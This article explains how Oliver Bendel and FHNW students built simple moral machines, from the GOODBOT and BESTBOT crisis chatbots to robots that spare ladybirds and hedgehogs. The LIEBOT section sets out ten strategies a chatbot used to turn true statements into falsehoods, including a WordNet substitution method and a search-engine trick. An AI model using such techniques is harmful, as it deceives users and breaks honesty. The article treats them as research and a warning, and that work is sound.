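# How Oliver Bendel's moral machines were built with students at the FHNW School of Business

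## From an idea to a student project

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher of technology and a business school professor in Switzerland. His employer is the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW). Since 2012 he has proposed chatbots, household robots and other machines that follow moral rules or deliberately break them, and students have built many of these machines during their degrees. His projects include GOODBOT, a chatbot for users in distress; LIEBOT, a chatbot that turns true statements into false ones; LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares beneficial insects; and HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a robot lawnmower that stops when it detects a hedgehog. All four are prototypes that test or illustrate an idea.

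Oliver Bendel is a philosopher and literary scholar with a doctorate in business informatics, the study of information systems in companies and public bodies, according to Robohub's profile *Oliver Bendel*. He took over an ethics module for business informatics students in 2010, according to *Social Robots in Olten*, a page on his robophilosophy website, and he also teaches data science students at the FHNW, including in a module called "Ethical Implementing". He has been a visiting scholar at the University of Potsdam since September 2026.

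The notice of that appointment, *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*, calls his approach to machine ethics "constructive-experimental". He starts with a moral rule and tries to turn it into a working prototype to find out whether the rule can be implemented. He then examines the prototype for limits, contradictions and unexpected consequences, and reconsiders the ethical idea in light of the results. The notice says he developed the prototypes himself, though students have done much of the building.

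### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that follow moral rules or make moral decisions. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and work in the field ranges from theoretical essays to working systems. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such systems, identifies two motives for building them. Some researchers want to prevent harm as machines begin to act with less human control. Others expect to understand ethical theories better by trying to program them. Bendel's method owes more to the second motive, although several of his machines also address practical problems.

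Bendel uses the term "moral machine" for a machine whose makers have given it moral rules. The term implies neither consciousness nor responsibility on the machine's part. The wider literature often speaks of an "artificial moral agent", a machine with some capacity for moral decision, and definitions of it differ. Many authors refer to a scale by the American philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes the following kinds, from the weakest to the strongest:

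- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it encourages its owner to be on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks first that the funds are available.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act.
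- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about something. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research, because full agents might never exist and he thought it too modest to settle for implicit ones. He also argued that programming an abstract idea can do much to refine it, which is close to Bendel's own reason for building moral machines.

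Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves it open whether an aircraft's autopilot is one. The line between Moor's implicit and explicit agents is also hard to draw, and some of Bendel's prototypes fall close to it. GOODBOT, for example, has a written rule against lying, except where not lying would hurt the user. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' version of Moor's scale, a machine is explicitly ethical if normative premises appear directly in its programming or reasoning, so GOODBOT would arguably qualify. But Moor himself requires sensitive judgement across a variety of situations, and a chatbot with a few fixed rules falls well short of that.

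Bendel focused on simple moral machines from the start. In one 2013 article, summarized on his website under the title *Abstracts*, he argued that complex moral machines might remain theoretical while simple ones were feasible. In another from that year, also summarized there, he added that simple moral machines often involve no complex dilemmas. A mower that stops for an animal, for example, does not have to weigh one life against another.

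### Why the setting favours small builds

A university of applied sciences is a type of Swiss higher education institution. Under Article 26 of the *Higher Education Act* (2011), these institutions prepare students for professions through practical studies and applied research and development. *Higher Education and Research in Switzerland* (2025), an overview from the federal education secretariat (SERI), associates fundamental research with the federal institutes of technology and the cantonal universities, and applied research with the universities of applied sciences. The FHNW, one of these institutions, was founded in 2006 and has about 13,300 students.

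At a university of applied sciences such as the FHNW, the bachelor's degree is the normal qualification. The range of master's programmes is limited and there are no doctoral studies, according to *Universities of applied sciences*, a guide from the conference of cantonal education ministers (EDK). At a traditional university, a doctoral student might spend years on a single system. At the FHNW, the obvious people to build a professor's machine are students near the end of a bachelor's degree, who have a few hundred hours each and need a result they can show. Within those limits they can build a chatbot with a few rules or a mower with a thermal camera, but not a general system for moral reasoning.

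The School of Business also has a standing system for work of this kind. According to FHNW's *Student projects*, a page for prospective clients, there are 450 student projects a year, which are offered to companies and organisations as a way to solve specific problems. Bendel could submit his proposals through the same system, because it also accepts topics from staff.

### Formats, hours and supervisors

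The practical project is a compulsory team module in the business informatics degrees. Full-time students normally take it in their fifth semester and part-time students in their seventh. Each member must work 300 hours, so a team of three has 900 hours, a little under six months of full-time work for one person. FHNW's *Wegleitung Praxisprojekt 2024* (2024), the rulebook for the German-language degree, sets the team size at three or four. In *Guidelines on Practical Project*, the rulebook for the English-language degree, Pülz, Grimberg and colleagues (2022) prefer teams of five but allow three or four. Both calendars have a kick-off event in June, a project assignment deadline at the end of September and a submission date in January. In the German-language degree, teams that write software must attach the source code to their report and demonstrate the program to their lecturer.

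Every project needs a client with a concrete problem. The client can be a company or an FHNW institute, and Pülz and colleagues expressly welcome topics from staff members' own research. Students without a topic of their own rank five from a pool, and software assigns the topics. A supervising lecturer advises the team on content and, together with the client, decides half of the grade. Project management coaches decide the other half, so running the project well counts as much as the moral machine itself.

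The bachelor's thesis comes in the last semester, and business informatics students write it alone. FHNW's *Guidelines on Bachelor Thesis 2022* (2022) put the workload at 300 hours, or 360 for business informatics students under the older curricula of 2012 and 2014. A thesis outside the official timetable runs for 16 weeks. Here too, a client sets the task, and a lecturer supervises the thesis and helps grade it. The client can be an FHNW institute or degree programme.

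These rulebooks give a fair idea of the scale of the work, but they are more recent than most of the prototypes, and the GOODBOT team of 2013 may have worked under somewhat different rules.

Other work began in a course module. In spring 2024 Şahan Hatemo, a data science student at the FHNW School of Engineering, took Bendel's module on ethical implementation and tested how an open-source language model handled the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a person can divert a runaway streetcar from five people towards one. Hatemo gave the model eight personas that differed mainly in nationality and collected 30 responses per persona in each round, over three days. The project studied an existing model rather than building a new machine, but it led to a 2025 conference paper in which Hatemo, Bendel and two others extended the test to three models.

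In 2019, Bendel supervised a student paper on whether a "morality markup language", a machine-readable format for moral rules, was possible. Simon Giller then developed such a language, MOML, in a bachelor's thesis. Bendel initiated the project, but Elzbieta Pustulka supervised the thesis, according to a post that Bendel's website groups with *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering*.

### From proposal to publication

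GOODBOT is the fullest example of the usual order of events. According to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, in 2012 a student acting on Bendel's behalf typed statements about suicide and self-harm into various chatbots, and most of them responded inappropriately. Bendel worked out some general considerations for a better chatbot, and then a practical project went out to tender within the school. Three business informatics students applied, developed the prototype with Bendel over several months, and presented it early in 2014, according to *The GOODBOT Project* (Bendel 2016). Bendel later presented the project at Stanford, and the media reported on it.

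LIEBOT took longer to go from idea to prototype, about three years. Bendel published an article on lying machines in September 2013, and further articles followed. Kevin Schwegler, then his student, built the prototype in 2016. In March 2017, Bendel, Schwegler and Bradley Richards contributed a paper on the project to the AAAI Spring Symposia, a conference series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

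Bendel sometimes made a design public before a team built it. He presented the design of LADYBIRD at the 2017 symposia, including a decision tree for the robot's behaviour, and then proposed the practical project to build it that spring. The morality menu, a set of controls that lets users adjust a machine's moral behaviour, began as an article in January 2019. An FHNW team implemented it for a chatbot in 2019 and 2020, and Bendel then wrote a second paper on the result. A thesis could also be one stage of a longer project. In May 2024, Myriam Rellstab presented interim results of her final thesis on moral prompt engineering, which uses written instructions and reference documents to steer a language model's moral behaviour. Work on the resulting chatbot, Miss Tammy, continued until February 2025, and Rellstab is the first author of the paper about it.

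The table sets out the main projects. "Not stated" marks a detail missing from the abstracts and project announcements.

| Project | Year of work | People named | Format | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOODBOT | 2013–14 | Three students, names not stated | Practical project | Magazine article, 2016 |
| LIEBOT | 2016 | Kevin Schwegler | Not stated | AAAI symposium paper, 2017 |
| LADYBIRD | Proposed 2017 | Not stated | Practical project | AAAI symposium paper, 2017, before the build |
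| BESTBOT | 2018 | David Studer (co-author) | Not stated | Handbook chapter, 2019 |
| MOBO, with morality menu | 2019–20 | Not stated | Team project, type not stated | Conference paper, 2021 |
| HAPPY HEDGEHOG | 2019–20 | Emanuel Graf, Kevin Bollier, Michel Beugger, Vay Lien Chang | Not stated | AAAI symposium paper, 2021 |
| MOML | 2020 | Simon Giller | Bachelor's thesis | Thesis; paper announced for 2021 |
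| SPACE THEA, a voice assistant for astronauts | Not stated | Martin Spathelf (co-author) | Not stated | AAAI symposium paper, 2022 |
| CARE-MOMO, a morality menu for a care robot | 2022 | Marc Heimann (co-author) | Not stated | Conference paper, 2022 |
| Miss Tammy | 2024–25 | Myriam Rellstab | Final thesis, level not stated | AAAI symposium paper, 2025 |

It is a fairly good guess that HAPPY HEDGEHOG was a practical project. *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* dates it from June 2019 to January 2020 and names four developers, which matches the schedule and team size of a practical project. There is less evidence for BESTBOT. Bendel, Studer and Richards share the byline of *The Bestbot project* (2019), but a byline does not show who was a student or whether the work counted towards a degree.

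The total number of projects depends on what one counts. Around the start of 2020, Bendel counted 13 inventions in machine ethics since 2012, nine of which he had implemented with others. In a post from around the start of 2024, he put the number at 25. The later figure covers social robotics as well as machine ethics, and it includes concepts that nobody built. It therefore does not measure how many working moral machines exist, and the two totals do not show that the number of machine ethics inventions nearly doubled in four years.

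In the 2024 post Bendel also claims that he and his "changing teams" are probably among the most active groups in machine ethics worldwide, but he gives no figures for other groups. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in their literature search, which allows a rough comparison. Nine implemented artefacts from one business school would be a lot next to that total, though the two numbers count different things because the survey excluded theses, machines built to behave unethically and papers with too little technical detail.

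## Building the chatbots

Bendel's chatbots developed out of one another. GOODBOT followed seven moral rules, LIEBOT reversed one of them, and BESTBOT combined GOODBOT's purpose with some of LIEBOT's technology. Miss Tammy was built after large language models arrived, and its developer steered an existing model instead of writing answers by hand.

### GOODBOT and users in distress

Bendel wanted GOODBOT to respond suitably where the chatbots in the 2012 trial had failed, for example when a user types "I want to kill myself". In the magazine article that announced the project, Bendel (2013) conceded that even highly developed dialogue systems could not understand a teenager's inner life. He thought a few simple rules would probably improve matters all the same, and proposed seven:

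1. GOODBOT makes it clear that it is a machine.
2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps as far as it can.
3. It does not hurt the user through its appearance, its gestures or its words.
4. It does not lie to the user, or it makes clear that it is lying.
5. It does not moralise, and it indulges in "cyber-hedonism", by which Bendel meant witty, quick conversation.
6. It is not an informer and does not analyse the user's conversations.
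7. After a while, it nudges the user back to reality.

Some of these rules can conflict. Bendel noted in the article that the nudge back to reality should wait while the user is discussing a real problem. The truth can also hurt, and a chatbot that never analyses conversations can hardly detect that someone is in danger. Three students, Christian Horn, Mario Moser and Justin Toubia, built the prototype, and Bendel cites their project report in *Das GOODBOT-Projekt* (2018). They changed two of the rules so that GOODBOT could lie if the truth would hurt the user, and could evaluate conversations only to improve its own statements and questions.

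The students used Verbot, a free program for making chatbots that came with a set of standard answers and a choice of avatars. The finished chatbot ran on a local computer. As Bendel described it in 2016, GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, and for some details about their situation and interests. It may already classify some users as critical because of their age and work situation. After that, it mostly lets the user talk and scores each input. Remarks that have no bearing on the user's condition leave the score unchanged. In an uneventful conversation, GOODBOT gives standard answers like an ordinary chatbot.

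If the total score suggests a risk to the user, GOODBOT escalates through three levels. On the first two, it asks further questions and tries to calm or console the user. On the third, it provides an emergency number, according to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*. Such a number is usually valid in only one country, so GOODBOT uses the computer's IP address to find a suitable hotline and offers to open its website if there is an internet connection. Bendel asked whether using the IP address this way makes the chatbot a spy.

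The scoring depends on words the designers anticipated, so a user who describes despair in unusual terms could go unnoticed, and one who quotes a song lyric could set off a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a question or a phone number. It would do much more if the chatbot called the police automatically, which Bendel discussed as early as 2013. According to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, such calls pose numerous risks and may be difficult to implement now that chatbots have millions of users, but offering support and an emergency number still seems effective.

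Bendel originally planned to test the prototype systematically, but his 2016 account gives no test results. In it, he says that extensive testing is necessary, especially where errors could have serious consequences. The design is plausible, but the account contains no evidence that the prototype helped anyone in distress.

### LIEBOT and its strategies

Bendel calls a machine that systematically produces falsehoods a "Munchausen machine", after the baron known for tall tales. He created LIEBOT's rule by reversing GOODBOT's rule against lying. Websites were publishing more and more automatically generated text, and chatbots were becoming popular. Bendel, Kevin Schwegler and Bradley Richards wanted to show how such systems could distort the truth, either in their operators' interest or after a hostile takeover. They set this out in a short paper in Jagiellonian University's 2016 conference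 proceedings, *Machine Ethics and Machine Law*.

Schwegler's prototype was part of a bachelor's thesis on the dangers of lying bots. He programmed it in Java and made it available on a website. It could lie about all kinds of things, but it specialised in energy drinks and in Basel as a tourist destination, with a separate store of lies and half-truths for each. Its avatar sometimes blushed and sometimes grew a long nose like Pinocchio's, depending on the type of lie.

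The thesis describes ten strategies for turning a true statement into a false one:

1. Negate the statement.
2. Use a database of false statements.
3. Leave something out.
4. Add something.
5. Exchange a piece of information at random.
6. Exchange a piece of information for a carefully chosen one.
7. Change the tense.
8. Change the degree of comparison, for example from "big" to "biggest".
9. Change the context.
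10. Manipulate the question.

A later post on Bendel's website, *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, gives the number as seven. The 2016 paper says the project implemented most of the ten, so seven is probably the number in the prototype. Neither text says which ones.

The paper explains the targeted exchange of information in most detail. One version uses WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges words from general to specific. To replace "car", LIEBOT moves up to "motor vehicle" and then to "self-propelled vehicle". From there it moves down a different branch at random, for example to "locomotive" and then to "electric locomotive". An earlier version went up only one level, but the replacements were often too similar to the original word.

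The other version uses a search engine, and it produced LIEBOT's best-known lie:

1. A user asks who the president of the United States is.
2. LIEBOT sends the question to Yahoo, which returns "Barack Obama".
3. LIEBOT enters "Barack Obama" into Yahoo as a new search.
4. The results page includes a section headed "People also search for", and LIEBOT picks a name from it, in this case Donald Trump.
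5. LIEBOT answers that the president is Donald Trump.

This was false in the summer of 2016, but the procedure does not check that the new answer is wrong. It works only if the related name is not also a correct answer, which can fail when a question has several. If a user asked for a member of the Beatles, LIEBOT might find John Lennon and reply with Paul McCartney. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards acknowledge that some strategies always produce a falsehood, while others are more like experiments that may not.

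They also gave the strategies different probabilities, so LIEBOT does not lie every time. This arguably makes it more deceptive, because a user could learn to reverse the answers of a chatbot that always negated the truth, but would not know which of LIEBOT's answers to reverse.

The paper illustrates the method with examples and reports no user tests, so it shows that a machine can produce such statements but not how readily people believe them. LIEBOT did not last, because some of the online services it depended on disappeared and the project had no budget. In *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), Bendel writes that only the chatbot's "corpse" could be stored on an Amazon server.

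### Can a program lie?

Raúl Rojas, an AI expert quoted in the 2016 paper, said, "Robots do not know the truth, hence they cannot lie." A related objection is that a lie requires intention, which is why an honest mistake is not a lie, and LIEBOT has no intentions of its own. Bendel replies in *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* that the intention was programmed in. In a way, the chatbot lies on behalf of its creators.

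LIEBOT differs from a broken clock, which shows the wrong time by accident. Schwegler designed LIEBOT to find a presumably correct answer first and then replace it. Bendel makes the same distinction for language models. A model that "hallucinates", or makes up false information, is not necessarily a Munchausen machine in the strict sense, because there is no intent, or at least none that anyone can easily prove. A language model that someone has deliberately manipulated comes much closer to LIEBOT.

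The reply is weaker as a claim about the machine itself. The people who made LIEBOT had the intention to deceive, and they used a program to carry it out. Similarly, if someone turns a signpost to send hikers the wrong way, it is that person who deceives them. The makers' intention was also very general. They wanted false statements, but none of them had to decide that LIEBOT should name Donald Trump. They also hardly concealed what they were doing, since they called the chatbot LIEBOT and gave it a growing nose. If lying requires an intention to deceive, it is doubtful whether even the makers lied to a user who knew what the chatbot was for.

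A clearer case is the "Heuristic Algorithmic Liar", a program that Rainer Hammwöhner designed on paper in 2003. It was meant to rent out as many rooms as possible at the highest possible rates. Its customers would have no reason to expect falsehoods, and its operator would profit from them. Even here, blaming the operator makes more sense than blaming the program.

The warning behind LIEBOT holds however this dispute is resolved, because a system that turns correct information into false information is a risk whatever it is called. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards also hoped that lying machines would help developers build truthful ones, which they called "Kant machines" in a 2017 paper summarized in *Abstracts*. Schwegler's thesis advises developers to use reliable sources and protect knowledge bases from attack. This advice is sensible, but it is not clear that reaching it required building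 a lying chatbot.

### BESTBOT and the user's face

GOODBOT could respond only to what users typed, and it drew on a closed store of answers. Bendel wanted its successor, BESTBOT, to recognise more problems and use more information. Bendel (2018) proposed a web-based chatbot like LIEBOT, connected to search engines and reference works. He recognised that this openness would make the chatbot less predictable. He also proposed using the camera in the user's laptop or phone, so that BESTBOT could estimate a user's age instead of asking for it, and use simpler language with a child. This would prevent users from giving a false age, though the software might also get it wrong.

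The more important addition was emotion recognition, which infers a person's feelings from their facial expression. BESTBOT could compare the inferred feelings with what the user typed and escalate or de-escalate if the two did not match.

David Studer built the prototype for a bachelor's thesis that Richards supervised. In the summary of the thesis, *The Bestbot Project* (2018), Studer argues that facial recognition detects emotions even better than text analysis, because people are more honest with their faces and have fewer reservations about expressing themselves that way. The summary gives no accuracy figures.

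If a user looks sad, BESTBOT asks how they are. If the face and the text disagree, it points this out and gives the user's own statement priority over the camera image, according to The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma*. The conversation can escalate over several levels, up to an emergency phone number. Studer also stresses that users should be able to confirm the system's conclusions. A wrong guess about someone's feelings is easier to correct if the chatbot asks before it acts.

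Studer adapted GOODBOT's seven rules and added five. The new rules require BESTBOT to:

- remain objective and not form a value system;
- be open about contradictions between its sources;
- tell users when their facial expression and their text do not match;
- follow the user's instructions about topics;
- pass no data to third parties.

The prototype still lacked the first two of these when The Decoder reported on it. One of the old rules had also been reversed, so that BESTBOT, unlike GOODBOT, was not supposed to indulge in cyber-hedonism. Studer concluded that a moral machine needs written rules that neither conflict nor leave room for interpretation. BESTBOT's own rules do not obviously meet that high standard, since the rule that it should help the user "as much as possible" leaves a good deal open.

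Emotion recognition made privacy a much bigger problem than it had been for GOODBOT, which was relatively secure because it was not internet-based. Bendel's 2018 article describes the risks. Strangers might access the stored data, link it with other data and pass it on. Faulty sensors or algorithms could lead to false conclusions, and over time the system could build up a personality profile. A nickname would offer only limited protection, because facial recognition can identify many people from the pictures they have left online. Users also often talk to chatbots at home, where they expect some privacy.

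Bendel thought that operators should tell users about the analysis, but he expected some operators to resist because users might then switch off the camera. One solution was for the chatbot to explain the risks itself. Similarly, the prototype asked for consent, explained what the data was for and let users delete all of it. Studer judged that with this kind of approach, the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the risks.

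Bendel was more sceptical about what would happen outside the university. He told The Decoder that large companies were very unlikely to give users this much freedom, and that BESTBOT showed how a seemingly moral machine could conceal an immoral one. His view is compatible with Studer's, because Studer was assessing a prototype with safeguards and Bendel was thinking of commercial products that might lack them. In their joint chapter, Bendel and colleagues called BESTBOT a moral machine "with some immoral implications".

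### Miss Tammy and moral prompt engineering

The earlier chatbots could follow only the rules and procedures their makers gave them. A large language model can already converse about almost anything, and its provider has restricted what it will say. Myriam Rellstab's task was therefore to change the behaviour of an existing system through moral prompt engineering, the subject of the bachelor's thesis she began in February 2024.

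The result was Miss Tammy, a chatbot for pupils aged 14 to 16 who run into conflicts online. Rellstab and Bendel (2025), in *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering*, describe it as a coach and mentor meant to calm conflicts, encourage constructive conversation and reduce stress. The name plays on "to tame", and the avatar is a lion tamer.

Bendel proposed using netiquettes, or rules for good behaviour online. Rellstab looked through the websites of dozens of Swiss schools and chose netiquettes that were short, concrete and easy to understand. Miss Tammy was supposed to follow them in its own answers and use them to assess pupils' behaviour and suggest better alternatives.

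Rellstab compared four language models and chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because it allowed her to create a "custom GPT", a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and documents. This required no programming and suited a budget of at most 500 dollars. She gave the chatbot several kinds of material:

- a description of its task and its roles;
- 50 instructions on how to answer, such as to use friendly language that does not talk down to teenagers;
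- a catalogue of 29 questions that pupils might ask, such as how to react to cyberbullying;
- the netiquettes, as files and links;
- sample dialogues between pupils and between pupils and teachers.

In one of the dialogues, a pupil wants to create a hate page about a teacher, and a classmate suggests talking to the teacher or the school management instead. Miss Tammy can look up the uploaded documents while composing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents supply facts, and the dialogues among them also give the model examples of the behaviour Rellstab wanted.

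Rellstab then tested Miss Tammy against the standard version of GPT-4o. Twenty pupils from two classes at a Swiss school took part in two groups, and each group used one of the chatbots.

| Measure | Miss Tammy | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Politeness and appropriateness, average score from 0 to 6 | 5.38 | 4.47 |
| Clearly formulated answers | 98.33% | 88.33% |
| Average length of answer, in words | 232 | 239.86 |

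In the abstract of their paper, Rellstab and Bendel call Miss Tammy's advantages "significant", but they report no statistical test and do not say how much the scores varied. The percentages would fit 60 answers per chatbot, of which 59 and 53 were clear, in which case the gap in clarity would be six answers. Different pupils used the two chatbots, so some of the difference could also come from the pupils or their questions.

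Still, it would be surprising if 50 instructions about tone and clarity had made no difference, and the results point in the expected direction. They do not measure whether Miss Tammy calms a conflict, which was the main purpose. Rellstab and Bendel say that it can and that it shows empathy, but for the claim about empathy they refer to their own internal tests. They also call the netiquettes the essential component, but the comparison cannot establish this because the standard model also lacked the instructions and sample dialogues. A version of Miss Tammy without the netiquettes would have made a better comparison.

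Rellstab and Bendel acknowledge that the group was small, that a language model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and that their choice of netiquettes was somewhat arbitrary. They also raise the moral objection that pupils cannot choose the standards Miss Tammy applies, which might undermine their autonomy. A human mentor also sets standards, but can respond better to a pupil's doubts and reconsider those standards.

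Working with a commercial model also caused practical problems. OpenAI's system altered Rellstab's instructions when someone opened the wrong tab in the editor. Early in 2025, the uploaded documents disappeared from many custom GPTs for unknown reasons, and Miss Tammy had to be rebuilt. Corrections continued until February 2025, six months after Rellstab had submitted the thesis with the pupils' results, so those results come from an earlier version of the chatbot.

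## Building machines that spare animals and adapt to users

Bendel's students built two robots that stop for animals, LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG. They found detecting the animals harder than writing the rule to spare them. In later projects, students let users choose some of a machine's rules.

### Annotated decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of questions that lead to a decision. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), Bendel proposed annotating these trees by writing the reasons for each question next to it. A tree covers one task, such as vacuuming or driving, and starts with a single question. Each question has a "Yes" branch and a "No" branch. A branch leads to another question or to an endpoint, an action that the machine can carry out.

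After choosing the machine, the task and the goal, the designer lists the tree's endpoints, then works backwards to find questions that lead to them. For a drone that photographs wildlife but not people, the endpoints might be to take no picture, to take one from a great height, or to take pictures from different heights. Bendel considers 10 to 20 questions manageable and recommends checking the finished tree for loops and dead ends.

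The annotations record the assumptions behind the questions. Moral annotations are compulsory, and others can cover economic efficiency or operational safety. Bendel's example of a self-driving car shows why a designer might need several kinds. The car checks for objects less than 40 metres ahead, though Bendel says a formula should replace this figure because the right distance depends on speed. It brakes for people, avoids larger animals and gives rare species special consideration. It does not brake for insects or molluscs, because constant braking would make driving pointless. An economic reason outweighs a moral one in this case, and anyone who disagrees can see where in the tree that happens.

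The annotations are for people, however. A program needs only the questions, branches and endpoints, so the robot would behave the same without the annotations. This is one reason to place such a robot close to Moor's implicit agents.

The table illustrates a short decision tree for a robot vacuum cleaner. The questions follow Bendel's description, but the annotations are simplified examples.

| Question | If no | If yes | Example of an annotation |
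|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything in the robot's path? | Keep vacuuming | Go to the next question | Operational: the normal routine is enough if the path is clear |
| Is it an animal? | Check for other hazards | Go to the next question | Moral: a household should not kill harmless animals needlessly |
| Is it small enough for the robot to suck in? | Keep vacuuming | Stop | Moral: the suction would injure or kill it |

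For a ladybird, all three answers are "yes" and the robot stops. For a cat, the last answer is "no" because a cat does not fit into the nozzle.

Getting reliable answers to these three questions is much harder than programming them, which a student could do in a few minutes. Bendel wants every question to be unambiguous and checkable with the available technology, but his paper does not explain how to achieve this. The programmer therefore has to choose the sensors, decide how long the robot should stop, and set a threshold for each answer. The threshold is needed because recognition software typically estimates how likely it is that an object is an animal, while the tree accepts only "yes" or "no".

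Bendel lists uncertain measurements as one weakness of his method and mentions Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, as an alternative. He also asks what should happen if the moral part of the software conflicts with the part that operates the robot.

His other criticisms concern the ethics. A tree need not refer to any ethical theory, so a designer might rely on a layperson's understanding of morality. It also includes only what a machine can measure, such as size or species. Many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and Bendel thinks developers should not ignore such feelings, although ugly animals also deserve protection. Annotations are compulsory, so the designer must give reasons, but those reasons may be poor.

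The car never got beyond the design stage. Bendel presented the idea to Daimler and Audi, among others, and got the impression that carmakers regarded dead small animals as collateral damage. He reports this in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022), a review of machines that encounter animals. He adds that some countries may prohibit braking for small animals, so a carmaker could not simply adopt his decision tree everywhere.

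### LADYBIRD

A vacuum cleaner was easier to start with because it can stop without endangering anyone. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) proposed three ways to recognise a ladybird. A colour sensor could detect red or yellow, pattern recognition could measure the spots on the wings, and image recognition could identify the whole animal. He wanted to combine these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red and have spots.

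Three business informatics students, Alen Brisevac, Simone Calcagno and Barbara Stierli, built the prototype in 2017. Bendel's *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019) cites their project documentation. They assembled the robot from prefabricated modules, adapted the decision tree and programmed the rules in Java. They used only the colour sensor, one of the three proposed methods, because, according to Bendel's review, they were short of time and had too little experience with the other technologies.

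The finished robot recognised an "abstracted ladybug", stopped in front of it and sounded an alarm, a woman's cry that the team chose "for reasons unknown".

The robot's colour sensor could detect only whether something of the right colour was in front of it, not whether it was an animal or how big it was. This was a much simpler test than the questions in the tree. The robot might stop for a red crumb and would probably miss a brown beetle. The summary of *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* is suitably cautious, saying that the robot could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects".

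The LADYBIRD prototype shows that students can connect a sensor to a moral rule and make a robot stop. Bendel gives no error rates for it, and it provides no evidence that a real ladybird would be safer in a home with such a robot. He calls the prototype "primitive", concedes that ladybirds on the floor are not a pressing problem, and says the main purpose was to illustrate the principle.

In the 2017 paper, Bendel also considered a robot that would collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release outdoors. The robot could then keep working instead of stopping, but it might injure the insects as it picked them up. He pointed out that a vacuum cleaner that recognises objects before sucking them up could also save dropped jewellery and money, which might make the technology easier to sell to people who do not care about insects.

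### HAPPY HEDGEHOG

Bendel returned to the idea in 2019 with hedgehogs, which robot lawnmowers do kill. In the review, he estimates that the mowers probably kill thousands worldwide every year, most of them young, though he cites no count. He acknowledges that this may be few compared with the number that die on roads.

Two of the four developers, Emanuel Graf and Kevin Bollier, also wrote the 2021 paper on the prototype with Bendel, according to *Abstracts*. The mower drives around autonomously and detects hedgehogs in two stages:

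1. A thermal imaging camera detects living creatures and other warm objects in the mower's path, and the mower pauses.
2. The mower points a camera at the object, and image recognition software checks whether it is a hedgehog. The team had trained the software on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs.

If the software recognises a hedgehog, the mower stops for an extended period. Bendel thinks it should also send the owner a message, since there may be nobody to hear an alarm on a large area such as a golf course.

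This detector is much better than LADYBIRD's colour sensor. According to Bendel, it recognised hedgehogs "with ease" in the laboratory, but his review gives neither the number of trials nor an error rate. He expects problems in real gardens if a hedgehog is facing away, the grass is tall and dense, or the lens is dirty, all of which a laboratory test can easily leave out.

Missing a hedgehog is much worse than a false alarm, which leaves only a patch of long grass. The two stages reduce unnecessary long stops, but either can miss an animal. As an invented example, suppose the thermal camera notices 95 of 100 hedgehogs and the software recognises 95% of those. If the mower resumes work whenever the software fails to recognise a hedgehog, it would spare about 90 of the 100. A cautious designer could have the mower stay away from every warm object, whether or not it looks like a hedgehog.

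That would also protect other animals, which the current design might injure. Bendel suggests training the software on pictures of foxes, birds and insects. This might work for foxes and birds, but most insects are about as warm as their surroundings and would probably not trigger the thermal camera.

To show that HAPPY HEDGEHOG makes hedgehogs safer, someone would have to compare it with an ordinary mower under realistic conditions, at night and in wet or overgrown grass. It would also be worth comparing it with an ordinary mower that runs only by day, because hedgehogs are mostly active at night and a timer might prevent many of the same injuries at almost no cost.

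A commercial lawn-cleaning robot in Bendel's review takes the opposite approach. The German company Angsa trains it on pictures of rubbish so that it can pick up cigarette ends and chips but leave insects alone. It should therefore leave behind any object it fails to recognise, whereas LADYBIRD vacuums up any animal it fails to recognise. Recognising rubbish seems safer for a cleaning robot because the designers do not have to anticipate every animal. This approach is harder to apply to a mower, which has to cut everything in its path.

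The HAPPY HEDGEHOG team built the more advanced of the two robots without an annotated decision tree, although Bendel, in a 2018 article summarized in *Abstracts*, had called such trees an important basis for developing moral machines. The robot's rule, to stop for hedgehogs, was simple enough that a diagram would have added little, and most of the work went into recognizing the animals.

In 2014, Bendel proposed CLEANINGFISH, small robotic fish that would remove plastic from water. He and a student examined the idea on paper in 2015 and concluded that the robots could disturb aquatic life and were too inefficient for large-scale use, according to a post grouped with *ACI 2026* on his website.

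### The morality menu

The makers of LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG decide which animals to spare, and some owners would disagree with their choices. Bendel noted in 2017 that people sometimes fetch the vacuum cleaner specifically to suck up spiders, woodlice or flies. Not sparing these animals would please such people, but it would contradict the idea of an animal-friendly machine.

Bendel argued that for machines in the home and garden, the individual morality of the owner is often enough. He was replying to critics of machine ethics, who often claim that moral machines need a global ethics and must fail because none exists. A vacuum cleaner can do what its owner would do, and customers can choose between models as they choose between fair-trade and ordinary coffee. This is convincing as long as the consequences stay within the household and one regards the insects as the owner's business.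 Someone who thinks that insects have moral claims of their own would not accept that the owner's preference settles the matter.

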